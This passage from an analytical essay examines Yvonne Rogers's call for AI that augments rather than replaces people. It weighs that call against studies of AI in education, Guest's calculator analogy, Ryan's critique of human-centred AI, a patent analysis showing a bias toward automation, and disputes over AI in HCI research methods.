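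More favourable summaries of the field may not be reliable. In *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess*, published in Education Week, Sawchuk (2026) reported that a new review had found fatal flaws in recent studies that pooled many earlier results and reached positive conclusions about AI.

Walker and colleagues distinguish students who use AI to produce their work from those who use it to help them learn. The first use can clearly do harm. In one experiment, Brazilian undergraduates who had AI finished a presentation faster but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. Another study found that after ChatGPT's release, students on an online mathematics platform began to spend less time on practice problems they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs, which were harder to paste. In supervised tests, they then did worse on the easily pasted problems relative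 to those with graphs.

The results for AI that explains material, guides practice or gives feedback are better but mixed. The review cites nine papers that found immediate gains in learning and four that found no advantage over ordinary materials or practice websites. Schwartz (2026) reported in Education Week (*Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*) that some uses looked more promising than others, but almost all came with caveats.

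A chatbot may help or harm learning depending on how students use it. In two recent American studies, college students who used general-purpose chatbots to learn unfamiliar material did better on later tests without AI. Earlier studies of Turkish high-school students and American undergraduates had found the opposite. Walker and colleagues think the results may differ because some students asked for explanations and others for answers, which would support Rogers's distinction between augmenting people and replacing them. But the studies also differed in their tools, tasks and students, and none establishes that explanation.

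Students' opinions are not a reliable guide to how much they have learned. In several studies, students who worked with AI liked it or found the work easier, but learned no more than other students. This is a reason to be cautious about the ratings in the ExtendAI study.

The review is also somewhat relevant to ExtendAI's rule that people must write before they get any comments. It found that working independently before consulting AI can make people trust it less, which may protect them from its errors. But experiments on when to offer help have given inconsistent results. Some American studies found that learning gains remained after three days to a week, while another, in schools, found no significant overall improvement on a delayed test. The review found no evidence on whether such gains last longer.

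## Objections, and the test inside Rogers's own field

Researchers who cite Rogers's 2022 commentary mostly use it to say what human-centred AI is, without discussing it further. Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou (2023), in *Defining Human-Centered AI*, reviewed 109 publications to see how they define the term. Their introduction quotes her phrase "the new zeitgeist", but their list of definitions leaves her out. About two-thirds of the publications gave no definition, and the rest most often used Shneiderman's. Her absence from the list is weak evidence about the merits of her argument, because the reviewers searched in July 2022, two months after the commentary appeared in print.

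The 2026 overview *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* describes frameworks by Shneiderman, its own author Wei Xu and several others, but does not discuss Rogers's. Rogers did not cite her commentary either when she, Churchill and colleagues explained human-centred AI in *Human-Centred AI or AI-Enabled HCI?* (2026), a short paper for a conference panel. They cited the mission of Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI and a book by Shneiderman.

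The commentary seems to have been a handy statement of a view many people already held. The serious objections are to that view and apply to Rogers as far as she shares it.

### Guest's calculator

Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, quotes the commentary and argues that the phrase "human-centred AI" cannot separate good AI from bad, because all AI involves human thinking. Guest defines AI as any relationship between people and a technology in which the technology seems to do some of their mental work, however little. This includes an abacus and an alarm clock, which replaced the knocker-upper, a person who went round waking workers. On this definition, people are already part of any AI before designers decide to include them.

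Guest would rather ask what a particular use does to the people involved, and distinguishes three kinds of relationship:

| Relationship | Typical effect on people's skills | Guest's judgement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancement | They gain skills | Beneficial | Doing arithmetic with an abacus |
| Replacement | No change | Neutral | An adult who can add using a calculator |
| Displacement | They lose skills or never learn them | Harmful | Having a language model write an essay |

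Guest uses "replacement" in a milder sense than Rogers, who treats replacing people as the thing to avoid. Guest thinks a machine can take over a piece of mental work without doing harm.

The effect of using a calculator depends on who uses it. A child who has never learned to add can type 48 + 37 and get the correct answer, 85, but misses the practice that would have taught addition. If a sum is too big for the calculator, the child is stuck, while someone who can add will split it into parts or use paper. Guest calls the child's use mostly displacement, and gives this as the reason schools keep calculators away from children who have not yet learned basic arithmetic. An adult who types in the same sum still knows how to add afterwards. Adults may forget how to do long division, but Guest thinks people tolerate that.

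Guest classifies the adult's case inconsistently. The paper's table labels it replacement, with skills unaffected, but the text at one point calls it "likely enhancement" because adults keep their skills and get answers faster. Replacement fits the definitions better, since the adult gains speed but no new ability. Other labels are also hard to reconcile with the definitions. For example, the table lists the camera as enhancement although it leaves the user's vision unchanged. The labels evidently depend on some judgement about what counts as a benefit. Rogers wants supertools to do more than speed people up. The adult's case matters to her argument because much of the AI that companies advertise as augmentation probably resembles it, letting people finish sooner without making them better at the task.

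If the same calculator harms one user and not another, its design alone cannot explain the harm. "Augmenting" then describes how a tool is used, and whether a designer can keep a promise to build augmenting AI depends on who uses it. The students who used AI to find errors in machine-learning code fit this pattern, since those who already understood the problem benefited more.

Rogers's best reply is that design still affects which uses are easy, and Guest's own example of the abacus supports her. An abacus is useless to someone who doesn't know how to move the beads, so it is a poor way to avoid learning. Guest cites research that found that using one benefits mental arithmetic. A calculator is designed differently and gives an answer to anybody who can read numbers and press buttons. In her 2024 lecture, Rogers wanted AI to probe and counter-argue. These roles are closer to the abacus,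 because a system can't argue against a position until somebody has taken one. ExtendAI was partly like this, since investors had to write a plan before it would comment.

Guest might not accept the reply. Guest labels large language models, image generators and chatbots as displacement, harmful and deskilling in every case, but assesses each against only one human activity (writing essays, making art and keeping someone company, respectively). One of Guest's main complaints is that users contribute nothing except a prompt. This is true of a student who asks for a finished essay, but not of one who writes the essay and then asks for objections to it. By Guest's own method, the second student has a different relationship with the model, which would need a separate assessment.

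The abacus comparison is limited because an abacus can't do the sum by itself, whereas the language model inside a sparring partner can also write the essay. If the designer blocks such requests, the student can open another chatbot. Schools dealt with calculators by making rules about when children may use them. Augmentation probably needs similar rules from teachers and employers as well as good design, and Rogers has said much more about the design than about the rules.

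Guest also objects that companies rely on badly paid workers, many of them in poorer countries, to refine the output of AI systems, and train those systems on other people's work without asking. Better conversation design cannot fix either problem. A sparring partner that greatly improved its user's thinking might still depend on both practices. Rogers's goal concerns the person using the system and does not cover how companies treat these other people.

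### Ryan on putting people at the centre

*We're only human after all* (Ryan, 2025) criticises the whole human-centred AI movement, and targets Shneiderman more prominently than Rogers. Ryan counted more than 1,600 academic texts from the movement and at least 27 universities that had set up laboratories or centres for it. Ryan examined 20 of the texts using the ideas of the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who held that "the human", as modern people understand it, is a fairly recent idea and may not last.

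The movement's starting complaint is that AI developers pay too little attention to people. Ryan replies that people build AI for people, largely by analysing human activity. Ryan argues that the movement is attacking a straw man, because nobody calls their own work "machine-centred". If its advocates mean that their values are more human than other developers' values, they have to say what is essentially human, and groups that thought they knew this have often used it to look down on everyone else. Ryan also points out a slip in Shneiderman's call for a "second Copernican revolution" to put people at the centre of AI, since most people remember Copernicus for moving them away from the centre of the universe.

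The fact that nobody claims to be machine-centred proves little, because a company would be unlikely to advertise it. But the argument does show how vague the word "human" is. When a firm automates its call centre, its owners benefit, its customers may or may not, and its staff lose their jobs. All of them are human, and the term "human-centred" does not specify whose interests the firm should put first. Rogers's goal is more definite, since she wants the person doing a task to go on doing it with new abilities. Ryan's criticism therefore applies less to her position than to the label "human-centred".

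Rogers is more vulnerable to Ryan's worry about combining people with AI. Some advocates look forward to a hybrid of human and machine intelligence, and one warned that people who don't use AI will suffer "major disadvantages". Ryan fears that those who cannot or will not join in may come to be valued less, perhaps even seen as less than human, and recalls how slave owners and the perpetrators of genocide described their victims. That is a long way from declining to use a chatbot, and Ryan gives no evidence that one leads towards the other. A milder version of the worry is harder to dismiss. If supertools work as well as Rogers hopes, people without them will have to compete with people who have them, and may then have little choice about using one.

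Ryan also sees a contradiction in blaming biased AI on human data and human designers and then prescribing more human control. Strictly, the two positions are compatible, because one person can catch another's mistake, but the objection is a fair warning to Shneiderman's followers that the person in charge may share the bias. Ryan traces much of the harm to the habit of sorting people into categories, which adding a supervisor doesn't change.

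The paper ends by doubting that anyone should want an approach concerned only with humans, given the harm people have done to the climate and other species. It offers little guidance on what to do instead, a weakness that Ryan acknowledges in Foucault's work too. *A plea for inhuman centred AI* is more constructive. It draws on the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard to argue for keeping human-centred AI, provided it adopts a broader idea of the human that includes vulnerability and novelty.

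### What companies patent

Ryan suspects that large technology companies like the human-centred label because it demands little of them, and calls this "human-washing". If Ryan is right, companies can be expected to praise augmentation while investing in automation. Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap*, looked for evidence of this in patents. They drew on their earlier analyses of 24,758 AI patents filed over about a decade, in which they had classified each patent by whether it emphasised automating job tasks or involving people.

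The patents mostly concerned automation. Those that reinforced existing technology mostly matched predictable tasks that people do alone. The more disruptive ones matched unpredictable mental tasks, also mainly ones people do alone. Few patents of either kind concerned work that people do together. In healthcare, too, many patents were for analysing heart and MRI scans automatically, and fewer were for systems that help a doctor plan treatment for a particular patient.

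Constantinides and Quercia offer four explanations:

- Augmentation is difficult. In one experiment they cite, an AI diagnostic tool was at least as accurate as nearly two-thirds of the radiologists, yet giving it to radiologists did not improve their diagnoses. They often overruled the tool when it was confident, and relied on it when it was unsure and their own assessment was better.
- HCI research seldom reaches industry. AI patents had cited 13.4% of the publications from the field's main conferences, compared with 25% from fields such as computer vision.
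- Men file most patents and receive most AI funding, and the authors think this has built a preference for efficiency and control into the technology.
- Automation pays sooner, because it cuts labour costs.

The last explanation is the most awkward for Rogers because better design does not change it. The authors accept this and recommend that researchers promote responsible design partly for its business benefits, such as avoiding expensive failures and legal trouble. They also want researchers to work inside companies and release prototypes for specific jobs.

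The patents support the general picture less firmly than the paper suggests. Companies patent what they hope to protect, which may differ from what they sell and from how people use it. A new way of asking a user questions may also be harder to patent than a new way of reading a scan. The authors infer a good deal from whether people do a task alone or together, which is separate from whether AI augments them. Judged by its type of task, ExtendAI would have looked like part of the problem, because it was for one person working alone on an unpredictable mental task. The figures also cannot show whether calls for augmentation have changed anything, because the paper does not compare patents from before and after those calls. They do show that automation was well ahead while the human-centred movement was growing.

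The automation of programming has since gone much further. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, says that Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. Whether this augments the company's engineers depends on the task. They have largely been relieved of writing code, but they may be able to attempt far more than before when deciding what software should do. Rogers's formula of augmenting people instead of replacing them assumes that the task stays the same, but here the engineers' task has changed.

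### When AI can do the researchers' work

HCI researchers now face the question of whether AI will augment or replace them in their own jobs. Rogers and colleagues wrote their paper for CHI 2026, held in Barcelona in April, where Rogers was to moderate the panel. They recall that in the early 2020s researchers like them were calling for AI to become more human-centred. After generative AI arrived in late 2022, "the tables were turned" and AI began to change HCI. AI can now search the literature, simulate users, invent data, analyse interviews, design websites, write code and even, they say, produce an impressive CHI paper.

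Some of their colleagues welcome this. Albrecht Schmidt and others argued in 2024 that design will need much less direct involvement from people, because language models contain so much information about human experience and can produce personas, surveys and transcripts at once. Models might also stand in for groups that are hard to reach. Another group, which included the panellist Elizabeth Churchill, described how generative AI could speed up every stage of a study. The company Synthetic Users already sells user research without users. It interviews what it calls "human-like AI participants" and promises accurate results.

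Synthetic users would be an especially poor way to test whether a tool expands people's thinking, as Rogers wants it to. A simulated investor can produce a plausible remark about ExtendAI, but has no habits of reasoning for ExtendAI to strengthen or weaken. The simulation may help find a confusing button before real people try the tool. Beyond that, it can only extrapolate from what is already known about people, which does not yet include how new AI tools affect their abilities.

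Personas are a less clear case. A persona is a description of an imaginary target user, with a personality, goals and annoyances, that helps designers keep a specific person in mind. Generative AI can write convincing ones in seconds. Critics object that designers can't tell how the model arrived at them or whom they represent, so designers may lose sight of real users. Rogers and colleagues add that these concerns do not arise when people write the personas. That is too generous to people, because a design team can easily invent a customer who resembles the team, and any persona is only as good as the research behind it. However, a team that has interviewed customers can check the persona against its notes.

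Researchers who insist on human participants may still receive AI-generated answers, because significant numbers of people who take part in online studies through services such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk use generative AI to respond. The panel paper asks what researchers should do when they discover this, since it casts doubt on their results, but gives no answer.

The sharpest dispute it describes is about reflexive thematic analysis, a method in which researchers find and interpret patterns in material such as interviews, and treat their own interpretation as part of the method. In October 2025 Tanisha Jowsey, Virginia Braun and three others published an open letter that rejected generative AI for this kind of research, and more than 400 qualitative researchers signed it. They argued that the analysis consists of making meaning, a human practice, and that generative AI cannot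 do this because it lacks consciousness and does not understand as people do.

Susanne Friese replied that the letter argues against a proposal nobody had made. She wrote that researchers who use generative AI do not want it to take over their interpretation, and that refusing it because it can't make meaning is like refusing a highlighter because it can't interpret a text. She thought researchers should work out how to augment their work with AI.

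Friese is right that a tool doesn't need to understand a text to help someone who does. But her comparison with a highlighter understates the risk of using AI. A highlighter marks what the reader has chosen, while a language model can propose the themes, and a researcher who sees its list first may have trouble seeing others. The letter's supporters could make this argument without mentioning consciousness, and it would hold whatever we later discover about what machines understand.

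Guest's calculator analogy fits better here than the highlighter analogy. An experienced analyst who has read every interview and drafted an account of them could ask a model to look for passages that contradict it. She would be using the model much as Rogers recommends, as a sparring partner. A doctoral student who asks the same model for themes before reading the interviews would be like the child who can't add, and might not be able to tell if the themes were bad. A ban protects the student but denies the analyst that check. Friese's approach allows the check but leaves the student unprotected, unless supervisors make sure that students learn the method first.

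Rogers and colleagues ask whether their field should embrace the changes or "put our foot down and resist", and what will become of it as a community if AI does more and more of its research, but they do not take a side. They mention researchers who are distressed at handing over skills that took years to acquire. Leaving these questions to the audience is reasonable, since the paper was meant to start a discussion. However, they do not ask the harder question of which parts of a study people need to do themselves to judge the rest. A researcher who lets software transcribe an interview can still check the transcript against the recording, but one who has never read the transcripts has little to check the AI's analysis against.
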